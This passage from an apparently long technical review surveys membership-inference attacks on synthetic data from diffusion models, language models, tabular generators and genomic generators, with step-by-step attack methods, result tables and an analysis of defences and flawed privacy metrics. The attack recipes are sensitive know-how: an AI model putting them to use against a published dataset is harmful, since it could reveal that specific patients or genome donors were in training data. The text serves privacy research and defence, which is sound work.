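Leakage does not fall steadily with n in this table. The model trained on 1,000 faces leaked only a little more than the one trained on 30,000, but the two runs also differed in length and in how Do and Alabi chose the non-members, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of n. It does show that tens of thousands of training images do not prevent leakage by themselves. The STL10-U and 30,000-face models each trained for about two steps per image, far below the 300 at which Bonnaire and colleagues' small network began to copy, yet both leaked. They also leaked very different amounts, so the number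 of steps per image does not determine the risk across datasets.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it looks because the members and non-members were not split at random from one dataset. The non-members came from ImageNetV2, which other researchers assembled later to resemble ImageNet, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the two collections apart.

To use DIME, an attacker must be able to submit a noisy picture with a noise level and read the network's prediction, which most commercial image services do not allow. Do and Alabi also let the attacker tune the attack on some known members and non-members.

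Differential privacy stopped DIME. When Do and Alabi retrained the 1,000-face model with ε of 1, 4 and 10, the AUC of every attack fell to between 0.48 and 0.53. But with so few records, differential privacy can make the images much worse. When Hu and Pang trained a model on 1,000 faces with ε of about 20, the FID rose from 58 to 394, so the images were practically useless.

### Models fine-tuned on a few hundred images

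Few organisations train an image generator from scratch. Most download a large model such as Stable Diffusion and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own pictures. The original training set may contain hundreds of millions of images, but these do little to protect the new ones. Their protection depends mainly on the size of the fine-tuning set, just as the protection of a small group of patients depended on the size of that group.

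Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, attack such models using only finished pictures. They exploit a flaw in the way developers add noise. Even at the highest noise level, Stable Diffusion's training images keep about 7% of their original strength, so the "pure noise" still contains a faint trace of the picture. During training, the network learns to use that trace. The attack has three steps:

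1. Run the public, original version of the model backwards on the target picture. This produces starting noise that contains a trace of the target.
2. Give this noise and the picture's caption to the fine-tuned model, and let it generate a picture.
3. Name the target as a member if the generated picture is close to it.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four small datasets. The table compares their attack with one that uses the same captions but ordinary random noise.

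| Fine-tuning images | n | AUC, random noise | AUC, prepared noise | Members found at 1% false positives, prepared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon drawings | 416 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 14% |
| General pictures (text-to-image-2M) | 500 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 22% |
| Flickr photographs | 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 16% |
| MS-COCO photographs | 2,500 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 22% |

The prepared noise made a large difference on every dataset. The largest dataset leaked most, so these results give no evidence that larger training sets leak less in the range from 416 to 2,500 images. However, the datasets differ in content, and Lian and colleagues did not vary the size of any one of them.

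The attack depends on the caption. When the attacker had to use captions written by another AI model, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.64 on MS-COCO and from 0.76 to 0.58 on Flickr. The attack also requires a service that accepts the user's own starting noise. Image-editing software often accepts this, but a publisher could easily switch it off. Not knowing which model the publisher had fine-tuned mattered less. The AUC was 0.89 when the attacker prepared the noise with a closely related version of Stable Diffusion, and 0.77 with a quite different one.

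### Common records are copied first, but rare ones may be easier to identify

The hospital example suggested that unusual patients are the most exposed, and Merger and Goldt found that diffusion models were more likely to copy photographs with few near neighbours. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*.

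They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings built from hierarchical rules like those of Favero and colleagues, but made some rules much more common than others. At regular intervals they generated 100,000 strings and recorded when each training string first appeared. Strings built from common rules appeared earlier on average, probably because their parts recur in many different training strings, so the model learns those parts sooner and needs less further training to assemble the whole string. Duplicates cannot explain the result, since no string occurred twice in the training set.

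They found the same order with 10,000 CelebA faces, which are labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". Faces with common combinations of attributes appeared in the output earlier than faces with rare ones. They used Bonnaire and colleagues' one-third rule to identify copies. That rule makes a copy harder to detect when the original has close neighbours, so it is unlikely to have produced this result.

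The finding does not necessarily contradict Merger and Goldt's. A face with common attributes can still have few near neighbours in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Merger and Goldt also asked which photographs a model copies, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues asked when each copy first appears.

A copy reveals membership only if the record would otherwise have been unlikely to appear, so neither result shows who is easiest to identify. Suppose a hospital publishes 100,000 synthetic records. A patient with a common record has about 10 close matches among them even if the patient was never in the training set. If the model also copies that record twice, there are about 12 matches, which is within chance variation. A patient with a rare record who was not in the training set would have 0.01 matches on average. A single copy of that record is therefore strong evidence of membership, even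 though the model copied it half as often as the common one.

If copying starts with common records, a publisher who stops training early may expose fewer people than the number of copies suggests. This holds only if common records have close matches in the population. In the experiment with strings, the rules allowed about 6.4 billion strings, so 100,000 samples would rarely include a particular one by chance, even a fairly common one. A verbatim copy would reveal a common record's membership almost as surely as a rare one's. The same is true of photographs and detailed medical histories.

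An attacker with the model can identify members before it produces copies. Do and Alabi's formula implies that isolated members are the easiest to recognise because both of its terms are close to zero for them, while neighbours make the signal less clear for members in crowded regions. They did not test this by comparing the two groups, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured when copies appeared, not how well an attack worked on each record.

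A search for complete copies can also miss earlier, partial copying. Well before they output whole training strings, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' models reproduced parts of them more often than the rules alone would explain, starting with the most common parts. Similarly, in a table of patients, a test for exact matches would miss a synthetic record that combines one real patient's rare diagnosis, age and postcode with made-up values in the other columns.

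## Language models: dataset size against model capacity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Like any network, it can copy only what it has room to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits of its training data such a model can hold.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

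Ordinary text is a poor test of storage. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or learned to multiply. Morris and colleagues therefore trained models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. One token takes 11 bits to specify, so one string takes 704.
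2. Train a model on the strings.
3. Calculate how many bits someone who has the model would still need to write the strings down. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token the model is sure of takes almost none.
4. Subtract this from the original number of bits. The difference is what the model has memorized.

They repeated this with more and more strings. The models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size the total amount memorized stopped rising. This plateau is the model's capacity. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. These figures are lower limits, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

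Once a model is full, additional strings have to share the same space. One of the models had 6.9 million parameters and a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough to store 35,000 strings of 704 bits completely. With a million strings, it had room for only 25 bits per string. The space per string shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like the trace in the hospital example.

### Membership without copying

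A model that stores only 25 bits of a 64-token string can't reproduce it. Spread over the string, those bits make each correct token about 1.31 times as probable as it would be by chance, and the model would have to pick the right token from 2,048 options 64 times in a row.

Recognising a training string is much easier than copying it, because recognition requires only a few of the record's bits and copying requires nearly all of them. An attacker who already has the string can multiply the 64 small advantages together, which shows that the model assigns it over 30 million (1.31⁶⁴) times the probability that a random guesser would.

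Morris and colleagues found the same separation in real text. They trained models on deduplicated 64-token passages from web pages and ran two tests. The extraction test gave the model the start of a passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the rest exactly. The membership test labelled a passage a member if the model's loss on it was below a cut-off. They scored the membership test by F1, which combines the share of member labels that are correct with the share of members found. Here guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0.

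The membership score was higher than the extraction rate in every comparison. In some cases the score reached 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero, so a search for copies would miss the leak, as with diffusion models.

Copying can also occur without a membership leak. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell to the rate for passages the model had never seen, which was above zero. Some passages are so predictable that a good model completes them correctly without having trained on them.

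### Membership scores by dataset size

Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the membership score from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size, and tested it on two larger models. The third column of the table is calculated from 3.6 bits per parameter. The dataset sizes appear to count passages, not tokens.

| Parameters | Training passages | Capacity per passage (bits) | Predicted score | Measured score |
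|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 33 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 297 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The larger model has nearly 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one and needs nearly 13 times as many passages to bring the score down to the same level. Whether 18.9 million passages is a large dataset therefore depends on the size of the model.

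Thirty-three bits would easily reveal whether a random string was in the training set, but on text the attack barely beats guessing. One reason is that the model uses part of its capacity for general patterns of language. Another is that some passages are easier to predict than others, just as plain portraits are easier for a face generator to match. The attack doesn't correct for this difference, and one that did might succeed.

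Commercial language models are trained on far more data than they have the capacity to memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which has about 0.12 bits of capacity for every 64 tokens. Their curve predicts that the loss attack does no better than guessing on an average passage from such a model's training data.

A language model can memorize unusual passages even when its training data exceeds its capacity. In one such model, with 20 million parameters and mostly English training text, the passages with the rarest words were the most memorized. The model reproduced one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

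### How a small table enters a language model

A hospital's table is tiny compared with these datasets. A table of 1,000 patients with 100 digits each contains at most about 330,000 bits. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model that some table generators still use, has 124 million parameters and can store about 445 million bits. Much of that capacity is already taken up by what the model learned earlier, but the rest is probably still enough to memorize the patients' records.

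The table can enter the model in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model on the rows, each written as a line of text. The model then generates new rows one token at a time. Anything it has stored about the patients is in its parameters, and n is the number of fine-tuning rows.

The other way is to paste some real rows into the prompt and ask for more like them. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but the real rows are in the prompt whenever the model writes a new one, so it can repeat parts of them word for word. The example rows are then the members, and n is the number of example rows.

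### LevAtt: looking for repeated digits

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, designed an attack for both cases, LevAtt, that needs only the published synthetic table. The attacker writes every record as a string in a consistent format and finds the synthetic string with the smallest Levenshtein distance to the target, which is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. As in the nearest-distance attacks, a small distance suggests membership.

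Numerical distance can miss this kind of copying. Suppose a real salary is 48,317 and the synthetic table contains 98,317 and 48,902. A nearest-distance attack would pick 48,902 because it is much closer in dollars. But 98,317 repeats four of the five digits in order, which is unlikely to happen by chance, and its Levenshtein distance from the real salary is 1, compared with 3 for 48,902. In a row with many columns, one wrong leading digit can put a synthetic record far from the original even if every other digit is copied.

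### Leaks from example rows

Ward and colleagues tested three models on 35 public datasets, with 32, 64 or 128 example rows and the same number of synthetic rows. LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini are general language models. TabPFN v2 is trained on tables and predicts one column at a time. The table gives LevAtt's average AUC.

| Example rows | LLaMA 3.3 70B | TabPFN v2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
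| 32 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Some runs leaked far more than the average. LLaMA and TabPFN each had an average AUC of 0.97 in their 20 worst runs. In those runs, LevAtt found 64% of LLaMA's members and 57% of TabPFN's without a false positive. On one set of baseball statistics, it perfectly identified all 128 of TabPFN's example rows, while attacks based on numerical distance and density failed.

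The figures for false positives are uncertain because each run had only 32 to 128 non-members. Picking the 20 worst runs out of about 300 also exaggerates the leak. With so few records, those 20 would average an AUC of about 0.6 even if nothing had leaked, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 is far too high to explain this way.

Ward and colleagues attribute the leak to models that write numbers digit by digit. That may not explain TabPFN's result, because TabPFN doesn't write text. It may instead be repeating whole values from its example rows.

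*Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already tested the same three models on the same datasets with 13 attacks, none of which compared strings, and took the highest AUC in each run. LLaMA's average fell from 0.71 with 32 example rows to 0.63 with 128, and every other model that learns from data also leaked less as the number of rows grew. Part of this fall comes from taking the best of 13 attacks, which will beat 0.5 by luck, and by more with 32 members than with 128. LevAtt's averages don't have this bias, and they fall too.

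These results also show that numerical attacks can detect some of the leakage. Ward (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, calls text-based generation "invisible to feature-space attacks", meaning attacks that compare column values, but this is true only for some datasets.

Rows with rare values were again the most exposed. On the four datasets that leaked most, Byun and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.81 for all of LLaMA's example rows and 0.98 for those with rare values. Using batches of 10 rows lowered the AUCs to 0.70 and 0.74, but the synthetic table then contained fewer rare values, and the correlations between its columns almost disappeared.

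### Leaks from fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models leaked less in Ward and colleagues' tests, except for RealTabFormer, which had the highest AUC on all five datasets. RealTabFormer also often produced near-exact copies in the Gen-LRA benchmark.

| Dataset | Training rows | AUC | Members found at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 36,584 | 0.70 | 35% |
| California housing | 16,512 | 0.62 | 17% |
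| Abalone | 3,342 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Steel-plate faults | 1,553 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Diabetes | a few hundred | 0.67 | 25% |

RealTabFormer's training checks the numerical distance between synthetic and real rows, yet LevAtt still detected a leak. LevAtt's AUC never exceeded 0.51 for the GAN and the variational autoencoder in the same test.

The largest training set leaked most, so the number of training rows does not explain the differences in leakage. The number of digits per row may matter more. When Ward and colleagues trained RealTabFormer on 10,000 artificial rows and added columns of ten digits, the attack became more successful until the rows had about 100 digits. Publishing more synthetic rows also helped the attacker. For the steel-plate data, a synthetic table ten times the size of the training set raised the AUC by up to 0.20 compared with a table the same size as the training set.

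Ward and colleagues tested three defences. Changing digits at random after generation hid members but spoiled the data. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 10 also stopped LevAtt, but classifiers trained on the resulting tables did no better than guessing. This method can't protect example rows in a prompt, because no training takes place. The third defence makes the model less certain of its preferred token during generation. It lowered LevAtt's AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55 and barely changed the overall distribution of the data. However, the researchers increased its strength until LevAtt failed, so the result is only weak evidence that it would stop other attacks.

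### A 2026 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, compared putting up to 100 real rows in a language model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on 10% or 50% of a table. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and tables of credit card transactions (1,296,675 rows), census records (32,561) and bank customers (11,162). Each version generated 10,000 rows.

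They divided the average distance from a synthetic row to its nearest real row by the average distance between neighbouring real rows, using only numerical columns. A ratio below 1 means synthetic rows are closer to real rows than real rows are to each other. They also counted near-duplicates, which are synthetic rows almost identical to a real row in those columns. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

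| Table | Method | Distance ratio | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 100 example rows | 7.97 | 11.0% |
| Credit cards | fine-tuned on 129,668 rows | 0.86 | 0.1% |
| Census | 100 example rows | 1.68 | 2.2% |
| Census | fine-tuned on 3,256 rows | 0.78 | 1.1% |
| Bank | 100 example rows | 1.17 | 0.6% |
| Bank | fine-tuned on 1,116 rows | 0.91 | 1.3% |

The ratio makes prompting look safer on every table, including the credit card data, where one in nine synthetic rows was a near-duplicate of a real row. Most of the other rows were so far from any real row that the average stayed high. The model saw the same 100 example rows each time it wrote a new one, so it was probably repeating them, although Pelusi and colleagues did not check which real rows the near-duplicates matched. With ten or fewer example rows, near-duplicates never exceeded 0.13%.

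The membership attacks did little better than chance. An attack based on the nearest synthetic row had an AUC between 0.499 and 0.506 in all 53 versions. An attack based on the model's loss scored 0.497 to 0.503 with prompting and at most 0.511 after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning result is plausible even with only 1,116 rows, because training made only one pass through the data. RealTabFormer allows up to 1,000 passes by default.

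The result for prompting is hard to interpret. Pelusi and colleagues report an AUC even for prompts with no example rows, where there are no members. With 100 members, the AUC would vary by about 0.03 between runs by chance, but theirs varied by only 0.001 to 0.002. The test therefore probably compared much larger groups of records than the example rows, and it does not contradict the leaks that LevAtt found.

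## Synthetic genomes: counting and modelling nearest neighbours

Genetic data are a hard case because the records are very long and few in number. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, about 99.5% of which are the same in everyone, so researchers usually record only the positions where people commonly differ, known as SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms). The public 1000 Genomes Project covers 2,504 people, and one extract from it lists 65,535 SNPs for each person.

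A few dozen SNPs can be enough to identify someone. If two variants are equally common at a position, two unrelated people carry the same pair there 37.5% of the time, and they agree at 30 such independent positions only about once in 6 trillion comparisons. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2025) cites studies in which 30 to 80 SNPs identified a person uniquely. Deleting the sensitive positions does not help much, because people usually inherit neighbouring positions together and an attacker can infer the missing ones from the rest. The 65,535 SNPs are therefore correlated, like the patients' weight and height, and amount to far fewer independent measurements.

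### Attacks on datasets of 117, 120 and 2,504 people

Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2021), in *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data*, used 1,000 SNPs from chromosome 13 in three groups: 117 Utah residents of European ancestry, 120 Han Chinese people from Beijing, and the 2,504 people of the 1000 Genomes Project. They attacked four generators:

- Recomb, a statistical model of how parents' chromosomes exchange pieces
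- a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a two-layer neural network that learns which positions vary together
- the same RBM trained on the real records plus extra ones from Recomb
- a WGAN, a type of GAN

The attacker trained generators with and without the target's record as shadow models, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of synthetic dataset apart, using summaries such as the frequency of each variant. Oprisanu and colleagues report a "privacy gain" equal to half the attacker's error rate, so 0.25 means the attacker does no better than guessing and 0 means the attacker is always right. The table gives the share of targets with a gain below 0.25, using the classifier that was most successful overall. Even a generator that leaked nothing would score about 50%, because the attacker would beat guessing by luck for about half the targets.

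| Generator | 117 people | 120 people | 2,504 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomb | 94–99% | 96–99% | – |
| RBM | 96–98% | 79–84% | 43–50% |
| RBM with extra Recomb records | about half | about half | – |
| WGAN | about half | about half | – |

The RBM exposed nearly everyone in the Utah group but showed no consistent leak when trained on about 20 times as many people. The larger dataset also mixes 26 populations, so its size may not be the only cause. Recomb produced the most realistic data for the two small groups but leaked heavily. The WGAN also reproduced most of their statistics well, yet the attacker could not reliably do better than guessing against it. However, Oprisanu and colleagues found that some combinations of target and training set leaked with every generator, and they could not predict which ones.

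They also added an artificial outlier to the data from the 2,504 people, giving it the rarer variant at every position. The attacks on this record did little better than guessing, although the hospital's copying generator would have exposed it completely. An RBM with 100 hidden units does not store every record, so it may have learned nothing from this one.

An attacker who knew only 50 of a target's 1,000 SNPs could fill in the rest with Recomb. When Recomb had also generated the synthetic data, the attacker could still infer membership better than by guessing for about 90% of the Utah targets.

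Language models trained on genomes seem to follow the capacity rule that Morris and colleagues found for text. Belfiore and colleagues compared the smallest GPT-2 with a model about a tenth of its size, using mutations from the 2,504 people. Attacks generally did better against GPT-2. About 95% of the mutations it generated occurred in the training data, compared with almost none for the smaller model. Neither figure measures copying of individuals, because a realistic genome should contain many mutations that other people have. The smaller model's figure partly reflects poor output, which included mutations on the wrong chromosomes.

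### Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy

Counting neighbours takes much less computation than using shadow models, which require a publisher to train many generators. Andrew Yale and colleagues designed a score based on neighbour counts for synthetic health records, and *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate it. The score needs equal numbers of real and synthetic records and a way to measure the distance between them. For genomes, this is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two records differ.

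The score, called nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy (AA), averages two shares:

- **Real side:** the share of real records whose nearest synthetic record is farther away than their nearest other real record.
- **Synthetic side:** the share of synthetic records whose nearest real record is farther away than their nearest other synthetic record.

If the two datasets are indistinguishable, each share is about 0.5. An AA near 0 indicates overfitting, and one near 1 indicates unrealistic output. The privacy loss compares the AA for a holdout set with the AA for the training set:

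privacy loss = AA(holdout) − AA(training)

Suppose there are 100 training, 100 holdout and 100 synthetic records. Forty of the synthetic records are near-copies of 40 different training records, and the generator drew the other 60 properly from the population.

1. **Training set, real side.** Each of the 40 copied people has a synthetic record right beside them, so none of them counts. About half of the other 60 do, which gives 30 out of 100, or 0.30.
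2. **Training set, synthetic side.** Each near-copy is closest to its original, so none of the 40 counts. About half of the other 60 do, which again gives 0.30. The training AA is therefore 0.30.
3. **Holdout set.** To people who were not in the training set, the near-copies are like any other records from the population. Both shares are about 0.50, and so is the AA.
4. **Privacy loss.** The result is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

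For this kind of copying, the privacy loss is half the share of records the generator copied. Copying 5% of them would give a loss of only 0.025, which is well within chance variation for sets of 100.

Yelmen, Decelle and colleagues (2021), in *Creating artificial human genomes using generative neural networks*, applied the score to generators trained on 1,000 Estonians with 10,000 SNPs each. The privacy loss was 0.027 for a GAN and 0.327 for an RBM, compared with 0.021 for a separate set of real Estonian genomes. A generator would get the RBM's score if about 65% of its output were near-copies. HAPGEN2, an older program that assembles new genomes from pieces of real ones, produced 747 exact copies of haplotypes. A haplotype is the sequence of variants on one of a person's two copies of a chromosome, so each person supplies two.

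### Why an average of 0.5 can mislead

Suppose a generator produces 100 almost identical genomes, all close to the population average. In a space with many dimensions, a real person is usually closer to the average than to any other real person. In the hospital example with d measurements, the typical distances are √d to the average and √(2d) to another real person. The nearest neighbour of every real record is therefore synthetic, so the real side is 0 out of 100. The synthetic records are closest to one another, so the synthetic side is 100 out of 100. The average of the two sides is exactly 0.5, the ideal score, although the data are useless.

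Xie, Tribout and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inherent genetic patterns and trait associations with deep generative models*, found this with human genotypes from the UK Biobank. Their diffusion model's score of 0.50 combined a real side near 0 with a synthetic side near 1. On chromosome 6, its output covered only 1.2% of the variety in the real records. A WGAN that covered 98% had an apparently worse score of 0.73.

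Kenneweg, Dandinasivara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generating Synthetic Genotypes Using Diffusion Models* that the same cancellation can hide overfitting, so they report the two sides separately. They trained diffusion models with four kinds of neural network on data from about 10,400 Dutch people, some with the nerve disease ALS, and on the 1000 Genomes data. In the table, the first number in each pair is the real side and the second is the synthetic side. The privacy loss is holdout minus training, recalculated from these values because the signs of the published figures are inconsistent.

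| Data | Network | Training set | Holdout set | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | MLP | 0.005 / 1.00 | 0.255 / 1.00 | 0.125 |
| ALS | CNN | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.735 / 0.68 | −0.03 |
| ALS | MLP + CNN | 0.405 / 0.92 | 0.485 / 0.93 | 0.045 |
| ALS | Transformer | 0.93 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.66 | −0.02 |
| 1000 Genomes | MLP | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 1000 Genomes | CNN | 0.765 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.995 | −0.005 |
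| 1000 Genomes | MLP + CNN | 0.385 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.22 |
| 1000 Genomes | Transformer | 0.285 / 0.82 | 0.345 / 0.92 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the nearest neighbour was synthetic for 99.5% of training records but only 74.5% of holdout records, so the synthetic data lay closer to the people in the training set. The training average of 0.50 looks perfect despite this difference.

The MLP + CNN network leaked most on the 1000 Genomes data. Its privacy loss was 0.22, which a generator would get if it copied about 45% of its output from its training data. Kenneweg and colleagues reported this figure as −0.22 and concluded that the network preserved privacy well enough, partly because no synthetic record exactly matched a real one. The network also produced the most useful data for training other models to recognise which population a person came from.

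A privacy loss near zero can also be misleading. With the MLP on the 1000 Genomes data, every real record's nearest neighbour was synthetic, whether or not the record was a member. The real side was therefore already at its minimum for the holdout set and could not fall further for the training set, however much the model leaked.

### PRIVET: how close is too close?

Adversarial accuracy gives one number for a whole dataset and does not identify the copied records. *PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) scores each synthetic record separately, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually small or large values.

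Let F(u) be the chance that two random people are within distance u of each other. The chance that none of N people is within u of a given person is (1 − F(u))^N, or about exp(−N·F(u)) when F(u) is small. At small distances, F(u) grows like a power of u. The share of people with a neighbour closer than u is therefore approximately

G(u) = 1 − exp(−A·u^α)

This is a Weibull distribution. The constant α reflects the effective number of dimensions, and A grows in proportion to N, which lets the method correct for the size of the dataset. When there are very many dimensions, a related formula, the Gumbel distribution, can fit better. PRIVET then works as follows:

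1. **Fit the curve.** Measure the distance from each training record to its nearest other training record, and fit G to the smallest of these distances.
2. **Rank the synthetic records.** Sort them by their distance to the nearest training record.
3. **Calculate the probability.** For the record in place r, calculate the chance that at least r synthetic records would be that close if none had leaked.
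4. **Compare with a holdout set.** Repeat the calculation with distances to the holdout set, and take the logarithm (base 10) of the training probability divided by the holdout probability. A score of −3 means that the closeness to the training set is 1,000 times less probable.

Suppose the curve predicts that 0.2% of 1,000 synthetic records, or two records, should lie within some distance of a training record. If ten do, the chance of finding so many is about 1 in 20,000, and around eight are probably leaks. A refined version of the score removes this excess before scoring the next record, so that a harmless record does not look suspicious just because many copies rank ahead of it.

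The holdout comparison matters when a generator is poor overall. Szatkownik and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and most of its output was blurry and far from any real picture. But a few outputs were copies, which stood out because they were much closer to the training set than the holdout comparison predicted.

### Tests with planted leaks

To test PRIVET on leaks of known size, Szatkownik and colleagues used real haplotypes in place of a generator's output. They divided 5,004 haplotypes with 65,535 SNPs into training, holdout and "synthetic" sets of 1,668 each. They then overwrote a random share of the positions in some "synthetic" records with the values from a similar training record. When they copied at least 20% of the positions in 10% of the "synthetic" records, PRIVET detected about as many leaks as Authenticity, an earlier nearest-neighbour test,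 with fewer false alarms.

They repeated the test with only 66 haplotypes in each set and 33,602 SNPs. PRIVET began to detect leaks when 18% of the positions in a single record were copied, or when about 5% were copied in 40% of the records. Authenticity also detected leaks, but with many more false alarms, and the privacy loss was noisy. Meehan and colleagues' copying test could not be run on so few records.

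A partial copy is detectable because unrelated genomes tend to differ at a fairly predictable number of positions. Copying 18% of the positions from a training record removes about 18% of the differences from that record, a large change compared with the usual variation. Similarly, a synthetic genome that joins half of one person's sequence to half of another's is about half the usual distance from each.

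These results are encouraging for small datasets, but the researchers planted simple leaks, whereas a real generator may distort what it copies. The fitted curves were also least accurate for the 1000 Genomes data and the CelebA faces. Szatkownik and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove a dataset is safe, because the score depends on the chosen distance.

### Crowding matters more than membership

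Szatkownik and colleagues also tried using PRIVET as a membership attack. They trained a diffusion model on 3,500 haplotypes, each with 805 SNPs that were chosen because they differ strongly between populations. They deliberately trained it long enough to overfit, for 12,500 epochs, and then generated 10,000 synthetic haplotypes. The attacker received the synthetic haplotypes and a mixed pool of 5,000 real ones, made up of the 3,500 members and 1,500 non-members.

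They compared three scores. The first, from PRIVET, depends on how close a record is to the nearest synthetic one. The second, also adapted from PRIVET, partly accounts for the distance to the nearest other real record in the pool. The third divides the first distance by the second.

| Score | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| PRIVET, distance to synthetic records | 5.8% |
| PRIVET, adjusted for distance to real records | 13.4% |
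| Distance to nearest synthetic ÷ distance to nearest real | 30.9% |

At this threshold, the simple ratio identified about 1,080 members and misclassified 15 non-members as members. Szatkownik and colleagues call it a raw-distance baseline, but it performs well because of the division.

Suppose one person's haplotype differs from the nearest synthetic record at 40 positions and from the nearest real one at 42, while another person's differs at 90 and 150. Raw distance makes the first person look more like a training-set member, but that haplotype would be close to any reasonable generator's output. Dividing the synthetic distance by the real one gives 0.95 for the first person and 0.6 for the second, so the generator has come unusually close to the second person, who has few near neighbours. Raw distance mainly reflects how many similar people there are, and only secondarily whether the person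 was in the training set. PRIVET's first score has the same weakness because it applies one curve to the whole population.

The ratio corrects for crowding much as van Breugel and colleagues' density ratio does. The distance gap, as Zhumagambetov and colleagues calculate it, does not need this correction, because members and non-members have equally crowded surroundings on average. An attacker trying to identify individual members does need it, because that average may not hold for any given person.

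Szatkownik and colleagues conclude that diffusion models overfit unusual records first, which seems to conflict with Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that copies of common records appear earlier. But isolated members are easier to recognise, so the attack would find more of them even if the model had overfitted every record equally. The experiment covers only one deliberately overfitted model. Dividing by local distances may not help as much elsewhere, since a similar correction backfired on the heart-failure data.

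## Census and bank records: leaks that distance tests miss

Most companies that sell software for generating synthetic tables check privacy by measuring distances between synthetic and real records. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the public claims of twelve of them. Eleven said their products complied with laws such as the GDPR. Six offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity checks.

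### How the pass-or-fail test works

The usual test compares the synthetic records with a holdout set:

1. Measure the distance from each holdout record to its nearest training record.
2. Find the 5th percentile of these distances, which is the value that 5% of them fall below.
3. Do the same for the synthetic records, again measuring to the nearest training record.
4. Pass the synthetic table if its 5th percentile is at least as large as the holdout set's.

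MOSTLY AI, one of the twelve companies, describes the test as a way to catch real data that has only had noise added to it. The hospital's copying generator produces such data when its noise width is small.

Vendors often add two more tests. One counts exact matches with the training set and fails the table if it has more matches than the holdout set does. The other divides each record's distance to the nearest training record by its distance to the second nearest, and again compares the 5th percentiles of these ratios.

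With 1,000 holdout and 1,000 synthetic records, the 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance. Suppose 40 of the synthetic rows are near-copies of training records. If the generator is otherwise faithful, about 48 of the other 960 rows will also fall below the holdout set's 5th percentile, and the table will fail. But if the generator is poor and its other rows are far from any real person's record, the table will pass despite the 40 near-copies.

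The test would also reject about half the tables from a perfect generator, ties aside, even though they are harmless. Such a generator would draw fresh people from the population, so its records and the holdout records would be two samples of the same kind, and either could have the larger 5th percentile. A generator whose tables always pass therefore produces records that are farther from the training set than real people are.

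*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that scores based on distance alone summarise the whole table when every individual needs protection, and that they exaggerate the risk where real records naturally cluster together. The holdout comparison deals with the second problem but not the first.

### Attacking one record at a time

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested whether synthetic tables that pass distance tests are safe. They used all nine combinations of three datasets and three generators. The datasets were Adult (48,842 people from the 1994 US census), Bank (45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign) and UK Census (569,741 people from 2011). The generators were IndHist, which fills in every column independently, BayNet, a Bayesian network that learns which columns depend on which, and CTGAN, a GAN for tables.

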